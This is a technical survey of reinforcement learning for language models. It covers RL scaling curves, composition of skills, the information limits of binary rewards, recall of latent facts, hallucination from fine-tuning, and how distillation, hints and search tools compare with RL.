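Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point after 1,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. It scores 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 4,000 and 56% after 9,000. Training for 99,000 would add less than 4 more points.

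The researchers tested the curve by fitting it to the early part of two long runs, one of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters and one of 50,000 on a larger model. The rest of each run closely followed the prediction. The larger model had a higher ceiling and, according to the survey, outperformed the smaller one using a sixth of the RL computation.

Some training choices only change how quickly a run approaches its performance ceiling, while others change the ceiling itself. Longer answers and larger batches raised it but slowed early progress. A run that has levelled off may therefore not have reached the limit of its base model, because a different recipe might take the same model further. According to the survey, however, model size is the most influential factor, which supports the view that the starting model matters a great deal.

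The curve describes average reward, so it doesn't show whether the model learned a new skill or became more reliable at an old one. A curve fitted early in training might also fail to account for a method the model adopts later. In the string-rewriting task, macros became common only after thousands of iterations, so a curve fitted before then could have predicted too low a ceiling.

### When new skills appear

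Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the results conflict because the models started in different states. Two measurements describe that state. One is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. The other is how reliably it carries out each step when told which one to take.

Qu tested this idea with two operations on five-digit strings, similar to the string functions of Yuan and colleagues. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 52814 gives 28145 and then 58145, while the reverse order gives 28148. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. The reward was 1 only if every intermediate string and the final answer were correct.

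Before RL, each model was trained with one of several kinds of SFT. The table shows pass@64 (%) on 150 new problems before and after the same GRPO training.

| SFT before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 combinations | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
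| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

All three models that had learned F and G separately could perform each operation almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned to combine them through RL. Before RL, Gemma had solved none of the test problems, but it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes seem to have been enough for RL to build on.

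This could also explain why Yuan and colleagues saw RL teach composition and Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not. A small difference in how often a model combines two steps could determine whether RL starts to work. The explanation is untested on their models, and Qu's experiment covers only small models on one artificial task.

The training a model needs depends on what it can already do. If it sometimes produces complete solutions and can carry out the steps, RL mainly makes those solutions more frequent. After 300 combinations, for example, Qwen3-1.7B already solved 89.3% of the problems within 64 attempts, so RL had little room to raise pass@64, but it raised pass@1 from 75.1% to 98.8%. Yue and colleagues' results on familiar maths fit this pattern.

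If a model knows the steps but rarely combines them, RL can raise both pass@1 and pass@64, as long as some of the model's attempts at the training problems succeed. If none succeed, the model first needs easier problems, rewards for partial progress or a few examples of complete solutions. RL did not improve Qwen3-1.7B without such examples, but with 100 of them the model reached a pass@64 of 48.2%.

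If the model cannot carry out a necessary step, RL has little to combine, and Qu recommends more supervised training first. The models that had learned only F still scored zero after RL, even when they had also seen 100 combinations. With 300 combinations they improved and used G correctly in some solutions, but they still failed almost every time when asked to perform G alone. A model can therefore have a skill that a separate test misses. Qu acknowledges that testing individual steps has not yet been shown to predict the results of RL better than counting complete solutions.

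## Whether reinforcement learning can teach facts the base model lacks

A model can combine steps it already knows into a new skill, but it cannot work out an arbitrary fact that way. Someone who knows every other phone number in a town still cannot deduce the last one. If pre-training never supplied a fact, the model can only guess it, and RL can reinforce the guess only if it is right.

A model that answers a question incorrectly may still have stored the fact during pre-training but rarely produce it when asked. RL should be able to make such facts easier to recall, because the right answer occasionally appears among the samples.

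### Guessing a ten-digit number

Suppose the fact is an arbitrary ten-digit number, such as a machine's serial number. Identifying one number among ten billion possibilities takes log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33, bits of information. A single demonstration contains all 33 bits, so the model doesn't have to search for the number during SFT, though it may need several passes to memorise it.

With a right-or-wrong reward, a policy that knows nothing about a ten-digit number has a one-in-ten-billion chance of getting it right on each guess. More detailed feedback makes the number easy to find. If the verifier checks each digit before the policy moves on to the next, the policy needs at most ten guesses per digit, or 100 in total. If the verifier instead reports whether each guess is too high or too low, the policy can find the number within 34 guesses by halving the range each time.

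RL can easily teach a model the answer to a four-option exam question it doesn't know, even with a right-or-wrong reward. A policy that guesses at random picks the right option a quarter of the time, so about 90% of groups of eight sampled answers contain both right and wrong ones. RL can then make the right option almost certain. In this case, though, the prompt supplied the candidates and the reward only had to provide two bits of information. More generally, RL is limited by the chance of guessing the answer and by how much the feedback reveals about a wrong guess.

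### How much information a reward carries

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an American AI company, gives a general version of this argument. In a policy-gradient update, the sampled answer alone determines the direction ∇ln π(y). Only the advantage A, which multiplies it, depends on the unknown reward function R, so the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\le H(A),$$

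where G is the update and H(A) is the entropy of the advantage. With a right-or-wrong reward, that is roughly one bit per answer, however long the answer is. Demonstrations supply information at every token, typically around one bit each.

The article's experiments fit the argument. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest possible version has about 3 million trainable numbers, yet RL that trained only these did as well on mathematics as RL that trained the whole network. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so at one bit per answer it provided at most 320,000 bits of information.

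A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information on average, and usually less. If a guess is right with probability p, the average is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits.

| Chance of a right guess | Information per reward (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.81 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0000000035 |

If each answer gave a full bit of information, 32 answers would nearly be enough to specify a ten-digit serial number. But blind guesses at the whole number provide almost no information. Thinking Machines counts 5.3 million sampled answers in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If all of them had been guesses at one such number, the chance of even one being correct would have been about 0.05%. Thinking Machines also notes that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also trains the model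 to predict what it observes could learn more from each attempt.

The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 small training runs in which a model had to memorise a random number. It reports that supervised learning was far more efficient than reinforcement learning, as the theory predicts.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) raises the question of why RL improves language models when rewards carry so little information. One reason is that choosing between existing behaviours takes very few bits. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, learning which of two methods suited each of two kinds of problem took only two bits but greatly improved accuracy. The number of bits needed to learn arbitrary facts grows with the number of facts, so a thousand unrelated serial numbers take a thousand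 times as many bits as one.

### Recalling stored facts without reasoning

Factual questions are a good test of whether RL can bring out latent knowledge. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer such questions from memory. The models had to give a short answer without writing out any reasoning first. A larger model compared each answer with the known correct answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0.

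The researchers removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. RL therefore never rewarded the tested facts, and any improvement had to come from what the models already stored or from better guessing. The table shows accuracy (%) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, PopQA covers many obscure people and things, and SimpleQA was designed to be difficult.

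| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.54 | 30.15 | 23.52 | 5.43 |
| SFT | 62.35 | 29.45 | 29.52 | 5.43 |
| DPO | 64.40 | 30.48 | 24.49 | 5.11 |
| RFT | 65.21 | 36.70 | 27.75 | 5.52 |
| GRPO | 69.89 | 46.39 | 31.44 | 4.74 |

On Natural Questions, GRPO also raised OLMo-2-7B from 22.79% to 36.91% and Qwen2.5-7B from 21.42% to 34.12%. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gained about as much, and PPO worked roughly as well as GRPO. The advantage over SFT was much smaller on PopQA, at 1.9 points for Llama and only 0.2 for Qwen. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained models barely helped, because the right answer was usually not the most common one.

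Some of the measured gain may come from clearer answers. People checked 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after it, and judged 56 of the earlier answers and 64 of the later ones correct. Of those correct answers, the judging model accepted 45 from before RL and 59 from after. It accepted no wrong answers, which is evidence against reward hacking, but it rejected 11 correct answers from before RL and 5 from after. In this small sample, the improvement was 14 points according to the judging model and 8 according to people.

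RL was much more likely to correct a model's mistake if the model had often produced the right answer in repeated samples before RL. Yang and colleagues took the Natural Questions test questions that the starting model got wrong with its most probable answer, and sampled 128 answers to each. When the right answer appeared in at least 65 samples, RL corrected about 84% of the mistakes. When it appeared in 9 to 16, RL corrected about 52%. When it never appeared, RL still corrected 6% to 13%, depending on the model.

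The more plausible explanation for that last result is that the models had already stored some of these facts and that practice on other questions made them easier to reach. Failing 128 times only suggests that the success rate is below about 2.3%, and RL gave no reward for these answers, so the result does not show that RL supplied absent facts.

The pass@k results are also close to what reweighting predicts. After RL, the model did as well in one or two attempts as it previously had in 16 to 32. The gap between the two models narrowed substantially by 256 attempts, so the starting model could usually produce the facts that RL had made easy to recall.

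### Why the hardest questions taught the most

Yang and colleagues also trained on equal-sized subsets of the data. Questions whose right answer had never appeared in 128 samples made up about 18% of the full training set, yet training on these alone produced 83% of the gain from the full set. Training on questions with 3 to 64 right answers produced 70%, and training on those with 65 or more produced 31%. These percentages add up to well over 100 because different questions can teach the same general improvement, so 83% is not the hardest questions' share of the full gain.

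The model could learn from questions it had failed in all 128 initial samples because training sampled 40 more answers to each, five in each of eight passes, and GRPO needs at least one success in a group. If a model's success rate on a question is 0.5%, it has a 53% chance of failing all 128 initial samples and an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 40 more. Among 1,800 such questions, over 300 would produce a right answer even if the model did not improve in the meantime. The average reward on the questions the model had initially failed started very low and rose steadily.

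The model could also have answered some training questions correctly by guessing facts it lacked, and RL would then reinforce those guesses. The experiment cannot distinguish this from recovering latent facts. This is less of a concern for the test questions, because RL never rewarded the facts they cover.

The method failed on SimpleQA, where Llama's score fell from 5.43% to 4.74%, Qwen's fell slightly, and OLMo's rose by less than a point. The researchers suggest that correct answers were too rare to provide a useful signal. SimpleQA also had only 2,000 training questions, compared with 10,000 for Natural Questions, but training on the other datasets barely improved SimpleQA scores either.

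A stricter check can make rewards just as scarce. Llama scored 32.12% on Natural Questions when the reward required an exact match with the reference answer, compared with 46.39% under a looser check. The model's knowledge was the same in both runs, but the stricter check gave no reward to correct answers that were worded differently.

### Training on facts the model has probably never seen

Sampling alone cannot show whether a model lacks a fact or just rarely produces it. For additional evidence, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, counted how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question occurred together in a large body of text available for pre-training.

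If the two never occurred together and the model failed the question three times, the researchers treated the fact as unseen and used it for training. If they often occurred together but the model failed three times, the researchers treated the fact as latent and used it for testing. The training and test sets covered different kinds of relation, so a model could not learn the common answers to one kind of question and reuse them in the test.

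The starting model scored zero on the test facts by design. The next table shows how many Qwen3-8B-Instruct recalled after each kind of training.

| Method | Source of the training answers | Latent facts recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | answer key | 0.96% |
| RFT | one batch from the starting model | 2.40% |
| GRPO | one batch from the starting model | 3.37% |
| GRPO | new samples every epoch | 7.69% |
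| RFT | new samples for every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO | new samples for every update | 10.1% |

Practice on one set of facts improved recall of another. Fresh samples mattered more than the choice between RFT and GRPO. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, however, GRPO clearly outperformed RFT even though both used new samples. One possible reason is that their version of RFT drew new samples only after each pass through the data. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, refreshing GRPO's samples that rarely also reduced the gain.

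The true gain may be slightly smaller than 10 points. A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time has a 73% chance of failing three times in a row, so the model could have answered some test questions correctly on another attempt without training. The low score after SFT suggests that this effect was small, unless SFT also made recall worse.

If the training facts were absent, the first rewards must have come from guesses. That is plausible for questions with a few common answers, such as a person's occupation. But the text count is only a proxy, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and the model may have been trained on other text containing some of these facts.

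### Reasoning towards an answer

Written reasoning can help a model recall facts that it does not produce when it answers immediately. To identify procedure code 57.95 in a medical catalogue, for example, a model can recall the relevant chapter, then the codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and finally that 57.95 is the replacement of a urinary catheter. Zhang and colleagues call this traversal of stored knowledge.

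In a multiple-choice test on such codes, the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8%. When prompted to go through the hierarchy first, V3 scored 71.7% and R1 scored 79.2%. The prompt contained none of the missing facts, so V3 must have been able to recall or infer many more answers than it gave without the prompt. The two models differ in several stages of training, so the original gap does not measure the effect of RL alone.

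Reasoning helped most when the path was long. Given two patent codes, the models had to name the nearest category that contained both. V3 recalled the shortest paths better than R1, but R1 recalled the longer ones better. The test had only 20 questions at each length.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used RL to train the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, letting it write out its reasoning. Before RL, the model scored 45.2% without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Telling it to think step by step added 1.1 points but did not help it on mathematics, which suggests that its earlier training had not taught it to reason about facts as well as it could.

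RL raised the score with reasoning to 70.0%, compared with 63.8% for SFT on the model's own correct solutions. These scores allow for differences in phrasing. Under exact matching, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, but this much larger gain includes learning the expected format. The model improved less on question sets it had not trained on, gaining 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. Its gain of 0.6 points on SimpleQA was not statistically significant.

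The reasoning grew from an average of 94 tokens to 107 but did not become visibly better. The trained model often just stated the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt found better recall, but these results do not show that RL taught the model to search its memory more systematically.

### When demonstrations contain unknown facts

In SFT, the demonstration includes the answer, so the model does not need to guess it by luck. But training a model to state facts it does not know may also teach it to hallucinate (present false statements as facts), as OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he compared a language model to a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and said that some hallucinations are wrong guesses.

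Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that if a model already has the facts in a demonstration's answer, SFT teaches it to use them. If the model lacks them, SFT may make it memorise that one answer, which is harmless but does little good. SFT may also teach it a general habit of answering confidently without the facts. Demonstration writers cannot easily avoid this because they do not know which facts the model has.

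One reader objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, the SFT models made things up less often than the RLHF models. However, those tests measured whether a model stuck to information in the prompt, while Schulman's argument is about questions a model must answer from memory.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on Google's PaLM 2-S, a base model. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they recorded its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They called a fact "highly known" if the most probable answer was always right, "maybe known" if it was sometimes right, "weakly known" if only sampled answers were ever right, and "unknown" if no answer was.

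They then fine-tuned the model on facts from one category at a time and tested it on different facts. The table shows accuracy (%) at the best stopping point and after 50 epochs.

| Training facts | All test facts, best point | All test facts, 50 epochs | Highly known test facts, 50 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
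| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

After long training on unknown facts, the model eventually learned them, so SFT can teach a model facts it lacks. But the model also gave wrong answers to almost half the questions it had reliably answered before. Facts that the model already recalled some of the time made the best training data, which means that SFT can also help a model recall what it knows more reliably.

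In mixed datasets, a simple linear formula predicted most of the variation in test accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u.$$

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model had learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points. In one such run, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Accuracy also fell on kinds of relation that did not appear in the training data.

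The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping training early avoided most of the harm, as did removing the unknown examples. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model on short factual answers, and they counted every wrong answer as a sign of hallucination. They report that the developers of Llama 3 used such findings to keep their instruction-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pre-training.

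*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two findings by other researchers about how these hallucinations arise. A fine-tuned model tends to answer unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in its training data were answered. Learning a new fact can also make the words of its answer more probable in unrelated contexts.

The first of these findings suggests pairing unfamiliar training examples with a different answer. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". At the best point in training, the model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions, and correct answers fell from 43% to 36%.

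Goldberg argues that RL discourages a model from making up answers, because such answers are usually wrong and score badly over time. Whether RL teaches the model to admit ignorance depends on the reward. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. Answering then has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, c was zero, so even a very unlikely guess had a higher expected reward than "I don't know". A penalty also has no effect on abstention if the policy never says "I don't know" during training, so Goldberg suggests using SFT to teach that response before RL.

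## Supplying what the base model lacks with teachers, hints and tools

RL has nothing to reinforce if a policy never produces a useful answer, whether the missing piece is a fact, a step in a proof or the words "I don't know". Developers can supply that piece by training the policy on a stronger model's answers, putting part of a solution in the prompt, or letting the policy look things up with a tool.

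### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

In distillation, a student model learns by SFT from a stronger teacher's answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 800,000 samples from R1, the successor to R1-Zero. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project, the company also tried its large-scale RL directly on a 32-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek concluded that this route "may not even achieve the performance of distillation".

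Yue and colleagues tested one of these students, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its pass@k was clearly higher than the base model's at every k tested, whereas Oat-Zero, an RL-trained version of the same model, fell behind the base model as k increased. But the student and Oat-Zero also differed in their training data, because the student learned from R1's samples and Oat-Zero trained on problems from the MATH dataset.

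In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 46,000 maths problems using either SFT on R1's correct solutions or GRPO with a check of the final answer. The table shows accuracy (%). MMLU-Pro covers many subjects besides maths.

| Test | Base model | Distillation | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 16.4 | 26.9 | 21.1 |
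| AIME 2025 | 6.9 | 25.5 | 17.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.7 | 52.6 | 48.6 |
| AMC | 45.5 | 59.8 | 62.1 |
| MATH-500 | 65.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 24.9 | 44.4 | 46.3 |

Distillation did better on the hardest maths tests, and RL did slightly better on the rest. Distillation's AIME scores in the table may be too low, because the student's answers to the 2024 problems averaged 7,344 tokens, close to the limit of 8,192, and some may have been cut off. Distillation took 64 GPU-hours, compared with 320 for RL, but the 64 hours exclude the compute used to train and run R1.

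The advantage did not hold for every model. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, RL's average score was about 1.5 points higher than distillation's.

### Whether distilled ability is new

A higher pass@k curve after distillation shows that solutions became easier to find, but not whether the student learned new mathematics or a better way of using what it already knew. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* and found that distillation enabled a model to solve more problems only when the distillation introduced new knowledge. Distilling reasoning patterns alone raised accuracy on easier questions and lowered it on the hardest ones, as RLVR did.

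*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) emphasizes reasoning habits more. In its experiments, distillation on a small number of examples outperformed RL from the same base model. The distilled model tried more approaches to a problem and commented more on its own progress. A small set of solutions cannot contain much mathematics, and much of the gain therefore probably came from knowledge the base model already had. Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment, in which a model improved by imitating solutions with wrong answers, also supports this explanation.

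The teacher already had any ability that the student learns from it through distillation. R1's ability came largely from RL on a much larger base model, which may itself have occasionally solved some of the same problems. Distillation therefore shows that a small model can acquire abilities its own samples rarely show, but it doesn't show that training has created an ability no model had before.

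Kim and colleagues also found evidence in favour of RL, since RLVR led their small models to produce good responses that the researchers had not found in the models' output before training. This result, like similar ones, depends on how many samples they searched.

### A teacher that scores the student's own tokens

Ordinary distillation trains the student on text it did not write, so the student gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher computes how probable it would have found each token. The reward for token t is

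$$r_t=\ln\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where π_T is the teacher and π_θ the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.5. If the student gave it 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the reward is +1.6. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) derives the resulting update, which has the same form as a policy gradient but with a separate advantage for every token.

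Feedback from a teacher helps most when a solution needs several unlikely choices in a row. RL that checks only the final answer rarely rewards the student in that case, but a good teacher can reward the first correct choice even if the student gets the second one wrong. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) credits this frequent feedback with making on-policy distillation more sample-efficient than RL on final outcomes.

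On-policy distillation is much weaker when the student almost never writes the right token. Let p be the student's probability for a token and q the teacher's. At a single position, the average update changes the token's score, before the softmax function, in proportion to

$$p\Big(\ln\frac{q}{p}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)\Big).$$

SFT on the teacher's answers changes a token's logit in proportion to q − p, where q is the teacher's probability for the token and p is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5, the student gives it one in a million, and both give the rest to a single alternative. SFT then pushes the logit up by 0.5, in relative units, while on-policy distillation pushes it up by about 0.000014, roughly 36,000 times less. If the student starts at 0.1 instead, the pushes are 0.4 and 0.2. SFT is therefore better at introducing behaviour the student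 lacks, while on-policy distillation is better suited to correcting what the student already writes.

The teacher also limits the result. The total reward, averaged over the student's answers, equals the negative of the KL divergence between student and teacher, so it is highest when the student matches the teacher. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a variant with several specialised teachers, in which each question goes to the teacher for its subject. A student could then combine skills that no single teacher has, but the training objective does not reward it for surpassing any teacher in that teacher's own subject.

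The teacher must also evaluate text it would not have written. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the student produces the text the teacher evaluates, so researchers need to check how reliable the teacher is on the student's own answers. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* argues that the teacher's guidance becomes less faithful further along these answers. For example, after the student makes a mistake, the teacher may give high probability to a natural continuation of it.

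### Partial solutions as hints

A hint gives the model part of a solution, and the model has to find the rest. Suppose a solution has two halves and the model gets each right 1% of the time. It solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, so only 0.16% of groups of 16 answers contain a success. With the first half in the prompt, the success rate rises to 1%, and about 15% of groups contain a success.

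*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied this to about 26,000 maths problems that a weak model had solved at most once in eight attempts. DeepSeek-R1 had written a solution to each. In one problem, a function f satisfies a complicated equation for all positive whole numbers, and the model must find every possible value of f(1000). The hint reveals that applying f twice returns the original number and that f leaves odd numbers unchanged.

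The researchers measured how hints of different lengths affected Nemotron-1.5B, a stronger maths model, before any RL.

| Share of the solution in the prompt | Problems never solved in 8 attempts | Problems solved all 8 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,812 | 6,391 |
| 10% | 3,589 | 6,506 |
| 25% | 3,155 | 7,159 |
| 50% | 143 | 17,741 |

Giving the model half of a solution as a hint made nearly every problem solvable, while giving it a quarter helped only a little. For training, the researchers kept only problems that the model solved in at most half of its attempts even with the hint. They ran GRPO for 100 steps with 50% hints and then for 1,900 steps with 25% hints.

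Li and colleagues prove that a suitable hint can reduce the number of samples needed to roughly its square root. But they assume that training with the hint directly changes the model's answers to the original question. For a real model, the question with the hint and the question alone are different prompts, and RL does not reward the model for writing the part that the hint supplies.

Hints can still help with the original problem. In the two-part example, if training raises success on the second half from 1% to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 0.9% of the time without a hint, even if it hasn't improved on the first half. About 13% of groups of 16 would then contain a success, enough for ordinary RL to start working.

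The gains remained when the researchers removed the hints. The next table shows accuracy (%) without hints, averaged over 32 answers per problem. The first column of scores shows the average across five sets of competition problems.

| Training of Nemotron-1.5B | Five-test average | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.1 | 49.5 |
| RL without hints | 60.4 | 59.8 |
| RL with 50% hints throughout | 60.3 | 59.4 |
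| RL with 50% hints, then 25% | 63.3 | 62.3 |

RL without hints accounts for 7.3 of the 10.1 points gained, so the hints added 2.8. The hinted model also learned faster, passing the final score of the model without hints after 1,100 steps instead of 2,000. Keeping the hints at 50% throughout was no better than using none, which suggests that a model can come to depend on them. It is less clear why 25% hints worked so well when they barely changed the difficulty of most problems.

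Hints also seem to have widened the range of problems the model could solve. Nemotron-1.5B failed all 32 attempts on 11 of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. After training with hints, the model solved six of those 11 and still solved every problem Nemotron had solved. Ordinary RL may account for part of this gain, but the model trained with hints also had a higher pass@k curve than the one trained without them. Nemotron might still have solved some of the six with more attempts.

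The method also raised a second model's average on the five maths tests, taking DeepScaleR-1.5B from 36.3% to 42.8%. The model's average on coding, logic and science questions rose by only 0.8 points.

### Demonstrations for the hardest questions

Ma and colleagues used complete solutions instead of hints, but only where RL had failed. In a preliminary experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with SFT and RL and tracked the results on 1,000 other questions. RL did better on questions the model had often solved before training. SFT did better on questions the model had failed in all eight attempts, but made it worse at some it could already solve.

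ReLIFT alternates between RL and SFT. GRPO samples eight answers to each question. If all eight are wrong, ReLIFT adds a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1 to a buffer. Once the buffer contains enough solutions, it trains the model on a batch of them for one SFT step and then returns to RL. SFT steps are therefore frequent early in training and become rarer as the model improves.

The table gives average accuracy on the same six tests as in the comparison between distillation and RL.

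| Training | Demonstrations | Average accuracy (%) | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL | none | 46.9 | 320 |
| SFT | 46,000 | 49.0 | 64 |
| SFT, then RL | 8,640 | 50.8 | 508 |
| ReLIFT | 8,640 | 52.6 | 416 |

ReLIFT leads SFT followed by RL by 1.8 points when both use the same number of demonstrations. Ma and colleagues emphasise its 6.7-point lead over earlier RLVR models, but those models were trained on different data. On the 2025 AIME, SFT alone scored highest of the four methods, at 25.5%, compared with 22.9% for ReLIFT.

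The choice of questions mattered more than alternating between RL and SFT. When the buffer held solutions to random questions that the model could sometimes solve, the average fell to 45.5%, below RL alone. When an SFT step followed every RL step, training collapsed and the average was 23.8%. ReLIFT's accuracy on the five maths tests after 400 steps ranged from 39% to 49%, depending on the size of the buffer and how hard a question had to be to enter it.

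The model had no demonstrations in its prompts during testing, so this improvement also lasted without help. But Ma and colleagues did not report pass@k, which would help show whether ReLIFT made more problems solvable or only made rare solutions more common. They acknowledge that their experiments amount to distillation, because the solutions came from R1. Human experts could write the solutions instead, but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

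### What a tool adds

Teachers and hints supply information during training, whereas a tool supplies it while the model is answering. If a model lacks a fact and has no tool, drawing more samples adds no information about that fact, because every sample comes from the same distribution, which does not depend on it. One of the samples may still be a correct guess.

A search tool can supply a fact the model doesn't know. A model that would need about ten billion tries to guess a machine's serial number correctly could find it with one search of the right catalogue. RL then only has to reinforce searching and using the result, which the model may already do occasionally.

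Some questions require several searches in order. For example, a model that does not know who directed a film must search for the director's name before it can search for the director's nationality. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts give it more chances to guess the name or the nationality, but it can never use one result to choose the next search.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each is limited to T rounds of tool use. With T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k. Increasing k shows the effect of more attempts, and increasing T shows the effect of more tool use within each attempt.

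### Reinforcement learning on two-step searches

The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, a tool that searched ten paragraphs per question, two of which were relevant. Half of the 200 training problems asked for a comparison, which takes two independent searches. The other half were two-step questions like the one about the director. The researchers trained one copy of the model by SFT on an expert demonstration for each problem, and another by GRPO on the same problems, using a check of the final answer.

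The table shows how many of 100 new problems of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts. The models could search up to five times per attempt, except on the maths problems, where they had no tool. The training data contained no maths.

| Problems | Starting model | SFT | RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparisons | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
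| Two-step searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On two-step searches, the starting model scored 36.3% with a single attempt, compared with 33.5% for the RL model. The RL model overtook it at about four attempts and led by four points at 64 attempts. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in maths, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the model could do.

A net gain of four problems is weak evidence for that conclusion. If RL had no effect and each of the six changed problems was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. The maths results show how much such counts can vary, since SFT on search questions raised the number of solved maths problems by five, more than RL's gain on two-step searches.

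Combining the two kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is more suggestive, but Zhai and colleagues argue that expansion is specific to questions that need searches in sequence, whereas the gain on comparison questions was just as large. The calculation also ignores differences between training runs.

Even a real gain at 64 attempts need not mean that RL made impossible problems solvable. Zhai and colleagues define expansion as solving a problem that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts, but they gave the starting model only 64. The RL model also averaged 45.5 different search sequences per question, against 40.1 for the starting model. More variety could raise the score at 64 attempts while lowering it at one, and a higher sampling temperature might have had the same effect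 on the starting model. Zhai and colleagues list tests at other temperatures as future work.

Zhai and colleagues argue that RL worked by reweighting, making the model favour existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer. Both models stopped benefiting from extra searches after two, so RL did not teach longer chains of searches. But reweighting does not fit well with the lower single-attempt accuracy, because favouring successful strategies should have raised it.

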